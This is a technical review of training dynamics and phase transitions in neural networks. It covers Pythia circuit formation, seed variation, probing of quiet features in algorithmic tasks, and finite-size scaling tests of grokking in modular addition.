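| Value | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of the step takes up the same amount of room, so the curve looks flat, then rises, then levels off, even though nothing started suddenly. A linear axis compresses early changes. The stretch from step 1,000 to step 5,000 takes up less than 3% of a linear plot of the full run, so almost any improvement there will look vertical. Neither axis is wrong, but the width of a rise has to be calculated from the data and divided by the time at which the rise happens, not judged by how steep the plot looks.

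Tigges and colleagues report that larger models have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and the average number of nodes of 0.9 for the date task, 0.72 for the name and verb tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in the range they searched, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the date task's correlation is significant. Larger models also mostly have more nodes to choose from. The smallest has 48 attention heads, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 1,024. A circuit could therefore contain more heads while taking up a smaller share of the network.

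### Circuits before the task is learned

Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model performs poorly, are generally not meaningful. A circuit qualifies if it keeps 80% of the model's score, but a model that can't yet choose between "Ann" and "Tom" has a score near zero. The threshold is then easy to meet, and which connections pass is close to arbitrary. If the heads in the circuit change completely as the score moves away from zero, the model may have built a new mechanism, or the search may only then have a signal to work with.

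Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models first learn to prefer the wrong name in the name task. In the official 160-million model, the share of prompts on which the right name beats the wrong one falls to 32% at step 2,000, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and later climbs almost to 100%. Meanwhile, the loss on ordinary text falls steadily, so the dip doesn't reflect a problem with training as a whole. The dip also appeared in all nine further runs of this size that they checked, with an average low point of 28%, and it persisted with new names and sentence templates.

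Dahiya and Blondin's explanation is that two computations develop at different times. Some heads learn early to copy names that occur earlier in the text, which raises the repeated name's score most. When they replaced these heads' output with an average taken from prompts without a repeated name, the preference for the wrong name weakened in all four models they tested. A head that lowers the repeated name's score develops later. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that accounts for most of this reduction at the end of training gives less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention at the low point. In three sizes of model, transplanting the head's final weights into the early checkpoint was enough to produce 35–68% of the total improvement by the end of training.

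The same internal signal can have opposite effects at different points in training. Overwriting the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name with random numbers raised the preference for the right name by 0.92 logits at the low point and lowered it by 4.1 in the finished model. A circuit taken from the finished model would therefore mislead anyone who used it to explain the early checkpoints. The 80% rule is also misleading at the low point, not just noisy, because the average score on this task is −0.75 there, and a circuit that reproduces most of that score favors the wrong name.

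Dahiya and Blondin got around the spacing problem by using a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with checkpoints every 50 steps during this period. Its low point comes at step 2,850. In the official models, the low points are at step 2,000 for 160 and 410 million parameters and at step 1,000 for a billion. The official low points differ by only one position on a thousand-step grid, which is too little to establish that larger models get through the dip sooner.

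### Ten seeds at five sizes

The original Pythia suite has one run per size on the standard text and another on a version with near-duplicates removed. A result from a single run might depend on its seed, since in the addition experiments the seed could decide whether a network succeeded at all. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten seeds per size. The new seeds change both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so a shared sequence of passages can't explain what these runs have in common.

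The runs were mostly very similar. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions began to improve around step 1,000 at every size. Simple classifiers that read grammatical and semantic information from the models' internal states improved on almost the same schedule, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. Models trained with different seeds gave the same answers to individual questions most often near step 1,000, when they had learned very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest this is probably because they all started from the same wrong default answer.

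Only 2 of the 50 runs stood out, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model size (410 million parameters). Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped sharply. These runs differed from the rest because their training became unstable, whereas in the addition task the runs split because some never found the solution. The pattern could mean that larger models are more prone to instability, but two outliers chosen at random from the 50 runs would share a size 18% of the time.

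The choice of seed can still make a comparison of sizes unreliable. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies finite-size analysis from physics to compare how weights change between checkpoints at the five PolyPythias sizes. It uses one run per size, always with seed 3, so its largest Pythia model is one of the two outliers. Finite-size analysis usually relies most on the largest system, because it is closest to the infinite limit.

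Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases of training. They summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a five-state hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of the states. Most runs passed through the five states in order, while the two outliers jumped back to earlier ones. For the 160-million-parameter model, the first change of state came at step 2,000, with zero spread across seeds.

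That zero is a product of the checkpoint spacing, since all ten seeds could have changed at different moments between two checkpoints. The states are also weak evidence for distinct phases, because a model with five discrete states will divide even a steady drift into separate states. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest comparing the changes of state with the formation of circuits, but they warn that the early changes may coincide too closely across seeds for the comparison to be informative. If every run changes state at the same checkpoint, the comparison can't show whether runs whose circuits form late also change state late.

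### Looking for transitions without choosing a task

All these measurements start with someone deciding what to look for. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, tried to do without that choice. They take a prompt, let the model continue it many times, and ask how much the distribution of continuations changes as some quantity varies. At each point on a grid they pool the L settings to the left and the L settings to the right. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of a continuation x in the two pools, the measure they mainly use works out to

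D = ½ × Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)), summed over all continuations x.

D is 0 if the pools are identical and 1 if they share no continuations. Each peak in D is a candidate transition.

The method finds real changes of behaviour. With the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", D peaks near T = 42 for a Mistral model trained to follow instructions. But the method finds trivial changes just as easily. When the prompt is simply a number, all the Pythia models have a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their vocabulary has a single token for each number just below 2021, while numbers from 2021 on are split into two tokens.

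A peak in D also doesn't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. Arnold and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and found a peak at about 0.5 for the smallest Pythia model. They saw a similar peak in a toy model that picks each word independently, based on its overall frequency, and concluded that "crossover" is the better description. Telling the two apart would require repeating the measurement at several system sizes, as physicists do with the susceptibility.

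To study training, Arnold and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps (which they call epochs). With L = 6, the outputs changed most at the beginning and again near step 80,000. The distributions of weights in individual layers had peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000. With L = 1 and very short prompts, the outputs had clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each of these output peaks came from a single odd checkpoint, where the output changed severely before returning close to normal at the next checkpoint, so they don't count these peaks as transitions between phases. They leave open whether the odd checkpoints are connected to the changes in the weights.

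Pooling more checkpoints suppresses such glitches. With L = 1, a single checkpoint whose outputs differ completely from its neighbours' gives D = 1 on either side of it. With L = 6, one such checkpoint at the edge of a pool raises D only to 0.09, while a lasting change of the same size would still give 1.

But pooling also hides changes early in training. With six checkpoints on each side, the first possible comparison is between steps 0–5,000 and steps 6,000–11,000. Induction heads, name movers and the dip in the name task all appear within the first pool. The method's failure to detect a transition when these circuits form is therefore not evidence that they form gradually.

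### What model size means in Pythia

Even with perfect timing, the suite would be an awkward instrument for finite-size scaling, because more than one thing changes from each model to the next:

| Parameters | Layers | Attention heads in total | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 48 | 0.0010 |
| 160 million | 12 | 144 | 0.0006 |
| 410 million | 24 | 384 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 128 | 0.0003 |
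| 2.8 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 0.00016 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 1,440 | 0.00012 |

The billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter model and a third as many attention heads, so it is the smaller system if heads are the parts that have to act together. The learning rate also falls by a factor of eight from the smallest model to the largest. A lower rate slows learning, which may be why the largest models were late on the name task. It could also stretch the rise in a large model enough to cancel any narrowing.

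Model size could instead serve as the control parameter. Biderman and colleagues write that after step 65,000, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more begin to do better on questions whose terms are common in the training text, while smaller models mostly don't. They call this a phase change. The checkpoints are close together at that stage, so its timing can be tested fairly precisely. The size threshold is much less certain. It lies somewhere between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and Pythia has no model in between. PolyPythias stops at 410 million, so there are no extra seeds to show how much the effect varies from run to run.

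The published checkpoints can show that a circuit forms at about the same time, to within a factor of two, in models of every size. After about the first 10,000 steps, they can also show whether a change narrows as models get larger, as long as the change takes several thousand steps. They can't show this for induction heads or name movers, which form too early.

That limit comes from the saved files, though, and the text and training code are public. The circuits form within the first 4,000 steps, less than 3% of a full run. A team could therefore train ten seeds of a Pythia model that far, with closely spaced checkpoints, using less than a third of the compute of one full run. They would also need to scale width, depth and number of heads together, and to repeat the runs at several learning rates, because the learning rate alone could change how many steps the rise takes.

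## Ten algorithmic tasks: internal features that form before performance improves

The Pythia models learn from ordinary text, which requires many skills. Their average loss falls smoothly, but it would do so even if the models learned each skill abruptly, at different times. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, avoided this averaging by training each transformer on a single algorithm. On most of the ten tasks, the loss barely changed over a wide range of training compute and then dropped. The researchers could already detect parts of the algorithm inside the networks before the drop.

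### How abrupt parts make a smooth average

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out how steps can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not, and that a share p_k of all predictions needs the k-th most common skill, with

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

If the network learns the skills in order of frequency, the loss still to be removed after n skills is the sum of p_k over the skills not yet learned, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.4, every tenfold increase in the number of skills removes 60% of that loss. When the network learns the hundredth skill, the loss on that skill falls to its minimum in one step, but the total still to be removed shrinks by only about 0.4%, which is too little to see on a graph.

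Michaud and colleagues then built such a mixture from 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network receives 100 bits and must output whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is even or odd. The loss on each puzzle plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, but on some it dropped at just one. The tokens with a single drop are extreme examples from a test set of about 10 million, and each model size was trained only once, so some of these drops could be due to chance.

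Even the loss on a single token can average over several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and grouped the answer digits by the shape of their loss curves. The groups matched the digits' positions (units, tens and so on), but none isolated the sums that need a carry, which made up at most 51% of any group. When the researchers split each loss curve into parts due to the weights moving in different directions, sums with a carry made up 97% of one group.

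The steps inside a smooth average don't have to be singularities. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and every smooth S-shaped curve has such a point. Each skill also follows an S-shaped curve in the solvable version of the puzzle mixture that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes. Studying one skill at a time removes the averaging, but researchers still have to test how sharp the remaining step is.

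### Eighteen thousand training runs

Naidu and colleagues chose tasks with textbook solutions so they would know which intermediate results to look for. Two of the tasks are adding and multiplying binary numbers. In "majority of majorities", a string of bits is split into four groups, and the network finds the majority of the four majorities. In "maximum subarray", it finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, and in "activity selection", it picks the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. The other five tasks involve graphs: breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest path, topological sorting and minimum spanning tree.

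The numbers to add had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 bits, the lists for maximum subarray had 8 to 64 entries, and the graphs had 10 or 11 nodes. The networks had 4 to 16 layers and represented each token with 8 to 512 numbers. No network saw the same example twice, which rules out grokking, the late switch from memorizing to generalizing.

For each task, the team set compute budgets from 10^9 to 10^15 arithmetic operations (10^16 for multiplication). At each budget they tried many combinations of network size, batch size and learning rate, and kept the lowest validation loss. This took 18,544 runs. They also plotted how the loss changed with more data at a fixed network size, and how it changed within single runs.

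Six of the ten tasks had a clear slow phase followed by a fast one in plots of the best loss against compute. For addition, majority of majorities, activity selection and maximum subarray, the loss was roughly constant and then fell almost to zero. A network that guesses a binary digit at random has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a trained network for 16-bit addition reached about 8 × 10^(−10). For multiplication and breadth-first search, the loss declined gradually and then more steeply, and the trained networks reached about 0.012 and 0.001 respectively. The other four tasks, all on graphs, had no clear drop in these plots, though some did when the network size was fixed.

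Because the loss is continuous, these drops don't come from the all-or-nothing scoring that affected GPT-3's arithmetic. But taking the best of many runs can also sharpen a curve. If one run in a thousand succeeds at one budget and one in twenty at the next, the best of 100 runs will fail 90% of the time at the first budget and succeed 99% of the time at the second. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because single runs also had a slow and a fast phase. However, the search varied the training settings, not the seed, so it doesn't measure how much the timing depends on luck.

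### Which features come early

Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to look for intermediate results. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature, such as the carry in a sum, from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. They trained a probe on 10,000 fresh examples for every token position and layer, kept the probe from the best layer at each position, and tested it on 1,000 more examples. They used probes on a network with random weights as a baseline.

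They call features that the probes could read during the slow phase "quiet", and those that appeared at the drop or later "loud":

| Task | Quiet | Loud |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The carry | The first number's digit in the next column |
| Multiplication | The carry from the final addition step | – |
| Breadth-first search | The queue of nodes waiting for a visit | – |
| Maximum subarray | Whether the previous number is negative | The largest sum of a stretch ending here |
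| Activity selection | – | The start time that belongs to each finish time |

The list of a node's neighbours appears under both headings in the paper. Within a task, features usually became readable at early positions first, but in breadth-first search they became readable at later positions first. In their 2025 preprint, Naidu and colleagues add that models don't always learn features in the order the algorithm computes them, since some features emerged at the same time as others that depend on them.

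The random baseline matters a great deal for the carry because the network's input includes the earlier digits of the answer. A carry out of a column is likely when the answer digit in that column is 0. In binary, the probability is about 3/4 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1, so a probe on an untrained network can get the carry right about 75% of the time from that one digit.

A probe can also compute a carry that the network hasn't computed. The carry out of a column equals the majority of three bits: the two digits being added and the opposite of the answer digit. A probe can compute this majority with a weighted sum and a cutoff, so it can read the carry perfectly as soon as attention brings the two digits to the right position. An early "carry feature" may mean only that the network has begun attending to the right column, which is still progress towards a solution.

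Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, observed this kind of progress directly in a one-layer network trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. While the loss barely changed, the share of attention on the relevant numbers rose steadily. The network had also learned the easiest part of the task, copying the first number.

### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

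Information can be present in a network without affecting its output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied small transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing this information from the network's internal state had almost no effect. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing position to the bracket it had to match, lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. Further tests suggested that nesting depth helps to direct that link, so a network may use a feature even if removing it has little effect.

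*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why unused features can form. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, training may make the network compute it at others too. Probes can also miss features that matter. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that some parts of the middle layers influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count there. In the last layer, probes could easily read the count from the same parts, but it no longer affected the answer. Probing may therefore suggest that a component formed earlier or later than it did.

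Naidu and colleagues tested for use by removing features. If x is the network's internal state and the probe computes w·x + b, they replaced x with

x* = x − [(w·x + b)/‖w‖²] w,

the nearest state at which the probe is undecided. They compared the damage with the effect of removing random directions. In addition, the results were:

| Removed feature | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
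| Carry: change in accuracy (points) | −41.2 | −50.4 | −75.1 |
| Carry: loss afterwards | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| First number's digit: change in accuracy (points) | 0.0 | −92.7 | −6.4 |

Removing the queue lowered performance by 43.6 points in breadth-first search, and removing the carry lowered it by 20.3 points in multiplication. In maximum subarray, removing the sign of the previous number lowered it by only 4.1 points.

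These results show that the probes read information relevant to the task, at least for the carry and the queue. But they don't justify the paper's claim that individual quiet features are "causally necessary". When a network gets a digit wrong, it gives the right digit a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that digit is at least 0.69 nats. An average loss of 0.046 therefore allows at most 7% wrong digits, which means the accuracy figures must count whole sums. A network with no information about the carry would get nearly half the digits wrong, so either the removed direction held only part of that information or later layers recovered what was removed. The larger drop in accuracy on longer inputs also comes mostly from exact-match scoring. If errors on different digits are independent, the error rate per digit is about 3% at 16 bits and 2% at 32 and 64.

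The erratic results for the first number's digit suggest that the effect depends on the network and the layer the probe came from. The team's plots show that this feature is loud in 16-bit addition, so removing it provides little evidence about quiet features in any case.

The timing of the removals is a larger problem. The networks in the addition tests scored 100% before the removals, so the fast phase was already over. The removals show that a finished network uses the carry, but not that the carry feature from the slow phase led to the drop. The finished network may use a different carry feature from the one that formed in the slow phase. The probes' loss on many quiet features rose again after the drop, which Naidu and colleagues take as a possible sign that the networks had switched to another representation.

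Gopalani and Hu provide better evidence for the causal step because they intervened during training. Multiplying the attention to the relevant numbers by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. A network that started with the finished attention weights had no significant plateau, but starting with the finished weights of the later, non-attention layer didn't help. In their task, slow learning of attention does delay the drop. The same test for addition would be to remove the carry direction throughout the slow phase and check whether the drop comes later.

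### How gradual parts produce a late drop

Naidu and colleagues suggest that the tasks are all-or-nothing, meaning that a network with only some of the necessary parts still gets the next token wrong. In binary addition, each digit of the answer depends on three bits: the two digits in its column and the carry into it. The digit is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. Beyond the first few columns, each bit is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network with the correct values of only two of them can predict the digit hardly better than chance.

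Now suppose that the network knows each of the three bits with probability q of being right, and that the errors are independent. It then gets the answer digit right with probability ½ + ½(2q − 1)³:

| Each bit right | Loss on each bit | Answer digit right | Loss on the answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 56% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 76% | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 86% | 0.40 |
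| 99% | 0.06 | 97% | 0.13 |

By the time the loss on each part has halved, the loss on the answer has fallen by only a fifth. Most of the improvement comes when the parts are nearly complete, or when the last one forms. This fits the 16-bit experiment, where the carry became readable before the drop and the next digit became readable only at the drop or later.

The change in function is real, since the network couldn't add before and can afterwards. But the answer depends smoothly on its parts, so it improves smoothly if they do. A crossover would therefore also produce a flat loss with hidden progress behind it. Researchers have found similar hidden progress in networks that learn modular addition, for which there is also a test with several task sizes.

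### Input size as a system size

Naidu and colleagues varied the input size to check whether the two phases appear at different levels of difficulty, but their addition task also comes close to a finite-size test because its sizes span a factor of 16. They report that as the numbers get longer, the curve of best loss against compute moves to the right but keeps its shape. On a logarithmic compute axis, this is the pattern of a crossover, as with longer answers in the GPT-3 formula. If the window narrowed as the size to the power −1/3, as in the random graph, it would be 2.5 times narrower at 128 bits than at 8. The formula for the answer digit gives no reason to expect narrowing, since each digit depends on three bits however long the numbers are.

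The paper gives no widths, so a modest narrowing could have gone unnoticed. Each point on the curve may also come from a network with a different size and learning rate.

For maximum subarray, by contrast, the slow and fast phases became distinct only for lists of more than 16 numbers. The transition may be starting to sharpen as lists get longer, but a longer wait before an equally fast drop would look the same, and there are only two such lengths, 32 and 64, to compare. Graphs with 10 and 11 nodes are too similar in size to help.

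Training on addition takes little enough compute to allow a proper test. A team could fix the network and its training settings, vary the amount of training data as the control parameter, and train dozens of seeds at each of the five sizes. For each size, they would divide the width of the drop by the amount of data at its midpoint, as in the test proposed for induction heads. They could also measure the carry at the same points, both by probing for it and by removing it, to see whether the individual parts sharpen as the numbers get longer or only their combination is steep.

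## Modular addition: a finite-size test of grokking

The networks that learned the ten algorithms never saw an example twice. When a network instead trains repeatedly on a small, fixed set of examples, it can memorize them, fail on new examples for a long time, and then start to get the new ones right. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported and named this delay. Researchers now routinely call grokking a phase transition, and one team has checked that claim with most of the tests physicists would use.

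The tasks in the 2022 paper are tables of arithmetic operations. In modular addition, the table gives (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p, for every pair of numbers from 0 to p − 1. On a clock face, where p = 12, 9 + 5 = 2. The network trains on part of the table and has to fill in the rest. In one run on modular division, with p = 97 and half the table, accuracy on the training examples was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took almost a million steps to get there. Power and colleagues did this run without weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero and usually helps networks generalize.

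The delay also depends strongly on the amount of data. When the training set contained about 25–30% of the entries in a table of permutations, each percentage point removed from that share raised the median number of steps before generalization by 40–50%.

### The circuit that forms during the delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo p. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then scores each possible answer c by roughly

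score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

summed over a few frequencies k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With p = 113 and only k = 1, the neighbouring answer scores 0.998, so the right one barely wins. Adding k = 30 gives the right answer 2 and that neighbour 0.90.

The researchers knew which frequencies a network used, so at any point in training they could remove those frequencies, or everything else, and measure the change in loss. These "progress measures" changed gradually. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, in which the network discards what it had memorized. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the sharp improvement on new sums comes during cleanup, because until then noise from the memorized answers overwhelms the circuit's output.

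So the circuit grows smoothly while test accuracy stays low, much as the carry did in binary addition. This explains the delay but doesn't settle whether grokking is a phase transition, because every finite network changes smoothly.

### Size, control parameter and order parameter

Bi and colleagues chose the prime p as the system size. Increasing p adds numbers to represent and possible answers, while the task, network and training settings stay the same. They rejected p², the number of sums in the table, because it only counts examples. They used only primes to avoid smaller groups of numbers that are closed under addition, such as the even numbers modulo 12.

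The control parameter is f, the fraction of the table in the training set. For the order parameter, they wanted a property of the network's internal representations. They fed sums from outside the training set to the trained network and recorded its internal state, a list of 128 numbers, just before the output layer. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these states, λ₁ to λ₁₂₈ in descending order, measure how much the states vary along each of 128 perpendicular directions. The order parameter is

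m = log[(λ₁ + … + λ₅) / (λ₆ + … + λ₁₂₈)].

The score m is 0 when the five leading directions hold half the variation and 4.6 when they hold 99%. A memorizing network spreads its variation over many directions, while one that has found the circular pattern concentrates it in a few. Computing m doesn't require knowing the circuit in advance, as measuring the strength of the frequencies directly would. The researchers took the logarithm so that the score has no upper limit near which strongly ordered networks would bunch together.

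Five is a practical choice. Three directions led to the same conclusions, and ten separated the two kinds of network less clearly. Each frequency needs two directions, one for its cosine and one for its sine, so five directions hold two frequencies and half of a third. Two networks that add equally well can therefore score differently if one uses more frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how frequencies emerge through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which components with favorable initial values come to dominate. Some of the scatter in m between seeds may come from these initial values and have little to do with how close a network is to a threshold.

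### Results of the two sweeps

The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 networks. The second covered six primes from 149 to 397 at 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds.

| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Binder curves cross near f = | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
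| ΔAIC in favour of a growing susceptibility peak | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Binder minimum, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

As p grew, m rose more steeply with f, and the Binder curves for different primes crossed near the same value of f, with no significant drift in the crossing point. A smooth crossover, unlike a true phase transition, could have failed either check.

The crossing point is reported to three decimal places but is less certain than that. The first sweep includes only f = 0.40 between 0.36 and 0.46, so its estimate comes from interpolation. An earlier analysis of the same addition runs gave 0.411. Bi and colleagues also discarded crossings away from the main cluster, which makes the reported spread smaller. Multiplication provides an independent check because, as Power and colleagues point out, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p is the same task as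 adding modulo p − 1 with different labels. The two thresholds should therefore nearly agree, and the estimate for multiplication was 0.431. An uncertainty of about 0.02 seems realistic, and it doesn't cast doubt on the existence of a common boundary.

For the third row, the researchers took the largest scatter between seeds at each prime and fitted two curves: a power of p, which grows without limit, and A(1 − exp(−bp)), which levels off as a crossover should. They compared the fits using AIC, a score that penalizes adjustable parameters, though both curves have two. AIC differences of 11.4 and 16.8 favour the growing curve by factors of about 300 and 4,400.

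### Whether the transition has a jump

The Binder minimum suggests a different order for the transition in each of the two sweeps. In the first, it extrapolated to almost exactly zero, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second, it turned negative at the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67, as expected at a first-order transition. But the values of m across seeds had a single peak even close to the threshold, which is evidence against a first-order transition. Bi and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about the order.

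The minimum of U can be negative even if the distribution of m has only one peak. If m followed an exponential distribution, with most seeds near zero and a long tail of higher values, U would be −1. A mixture with 20% of seeds at a high value and the rest near zero would give −0.67, but the team's test for a gap between clusters requires a similar number of seeds on each side, so it would probably miss such an uneven split. They also inspected smoothed histograms, which should have shown a clean split, so a long tail is the likelier explanation, and a few seeds in that tail can change U a lot.

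The main theoretical case for a jump comes from Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They analysed networks that train with random noise in every update until they reach equilibrium. In such a network, the probability that a neuron carries a given frequency with strength Φ is proportional to exp(−P s(Φ)), where P is the modulus. If the strength is the same for both inputs, their formula reduces to

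s(Φ) = Φ − ua²Φ² + (γ/3)Φ³.

Here a² measures the network's remaining error (a² = 1 before it has learned anything), u grows as the noise falls, and γ is the strength of an extra penalty on large weights. When u is small, neurons stay near Φ = 0, where s is lowest. When ua² reaches 2√(γ/3), a second minimum at a large Φ becomes as deep as the one at Φ = 0, and neurons begin to move there.

These neurons reduce the error, which lowers ua² and keeps the rest from following at once. The two minima stay equally deep over a range of noise strengths, much as water and steam coexist in a closed container. In the worked example with P = 401, the mixed state begins at a noise strength of about 0.227 and ends at 0.175, while the size of a falls from 1 to 0.7.

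In this theory, the two phases coexist among the neurons of a single network. The network's error has a kink but no jump where the mixed state begins, and different seeds should give similar results, so a single peak in the distribution over seeds isn't evidence against the theory. A better test would be to plot a histogram, for each network, of the strength of one frequency across its neurons. It should have two peaks if the theory is right.

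The theory leaves out much of what makes grokking unusual. Its control parameters are noise, data and width, but not training time, so it can't describe the delay before a network generalizes. For modular addition, it assumes that the network trains on the whole table, so it can't predict a threshold in f. Rubin and colleagues compared the theory with networks trained to learn a cubic polynomial, using 200 networks at each size. The transition sharpened as they increased the width, input size and dataset size together.

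Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) conclude the opposite in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* Glass forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle, and the molecules then rearrange very slowly. The researchers compare training loss to energy, memorization to the fast cooling, and generalization to the slow rearrangement. They estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that have a given training loss and test accuracy. If grokking were a first-order transition, settings between memorization and generalization should be scarce, which would create a barrier. The researchers found no barrier in either of the two tasks that showed grokking.

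That result comes from a single size, p = 67, with half the table in the training set. A barrier between two phases should grow with size, so it could be too small to see at p = 67 and still matter at p = 397. A training fraction of 0.5 is also well above the threshold near 0.4, and the barrier disappears far enough above a first-order transition. The absence of a barrier at that point counts against explaining the delay as a wait to cross one, but it is little evidence of what happens at the threshold.

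### How much of the evidence excludes a crossover

The levelling curve is a weak alternative to test the power law against. It starts at zero and never rises faster than in proportion to p, so any peaks that grow faster than that will favour the power law, even if they would level off at larger p. For example, a peak height of p²/(p² + 400²) can never exceed 1, but it rises 29-fold between p = 53 and p = 397. Bi and colleagues describe their comparison as a test against one simple alternative, and including a few more saturating curves would have made it much stronger. The primes also span less than a factor of eight, and growth over a short range of sizes was misleading in the Higgs model.

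Bi and colleagues also define susceptibility in an unusual way, multiplying the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by the system size. They argue that the prefactor doesn't affect the conclusion, but this is true only if the prefactor stays constant as p grows. As a system grows, the variance at the threshold shrinks at a continuous transition, as in the random graph, and levels off at a first-order one. At either kind of transition, the variance itself grows only if the scale of the order parameter also grows.

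That could be happening here, because m has no upper limit and its curves shift upwards as p increases. Dividing each prime's variance by the square of the gap between its lowest and highest average m would remove this effect. The choice of prefactor was cautious in one respect, since multiplying by p would have made even a constant variance appear to grow with p.

The logarithm also weakens the argument for a common Binder crossing, because that argument requires m itself to obey the scaling form. If the ratio inside the logarithm obeyed that form instead, the factor p^(−β/ν) would become a subtracted term, (β/ν) log p, which doesn't cancel in U. Subtracting a constant from m can change U considerably. For example, U is 0.54 for a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, but 0.17 if the mean is 1. The observed crossings therefore support the team's case, but the theory doesn't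 guarantee that they mark a threshold. As a further check, the team tried to estimate the exponents and got values of 1/ν ranging from 0.5 to 3.0.

### What the experiment held fixed

Every network trained for at most 40,000 steps on batches of 512 sums. Larger primes have larger tables, so the networks went through them fewer times. At f = 0.4:

| p | Sums in the training set | Passes through them in 40,000 steps | Times each number is the first of a pair |
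|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1,123 | 18,200 | 21 |
| 149 | 8,880 | 2,300 | 60 |
| 251 | 25,200 | 810 | 100 |
| 397 | 63,043 | 325 | 159 |

The final score is the average of m over roughly the last 1,000 steps. A run could stop early only after it had generalized. A run that would have generalized at step 45,000, after training ended, counts as a memorizer.

Suppose generalization takes the same number of passes at every prime, and that number rises by 45% for each percentage point of data removed, as in the permutation task. The sevenfold drop in passes from p = 149 to p = 397 would then raise the boundary by about five percentage points. The crossings in the second sweep were much closer together than that.

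But passes may not be the right measure of time. Weight decay acts once per step, so by step 40,000 it had acted equally often on every network. Larger primes also give more training examples per number at the same training fraction f. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) studies a solvable model in which the grokking delay depends mainly on the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. For modular addition with one input for each symbol in each position, that ratio is 2p/(fp²) = 2/(fp), which falls as p grows. If the ratio also mattered in the transformer, larger primes would need a smaller fraction of the table. The effects of fewer passes and more examples per number could then roughly cancel, and the boundary would seem to stay in one place. That would be a coincidence, but not a very unlikely one, since p varies only by a factor of 2.7.

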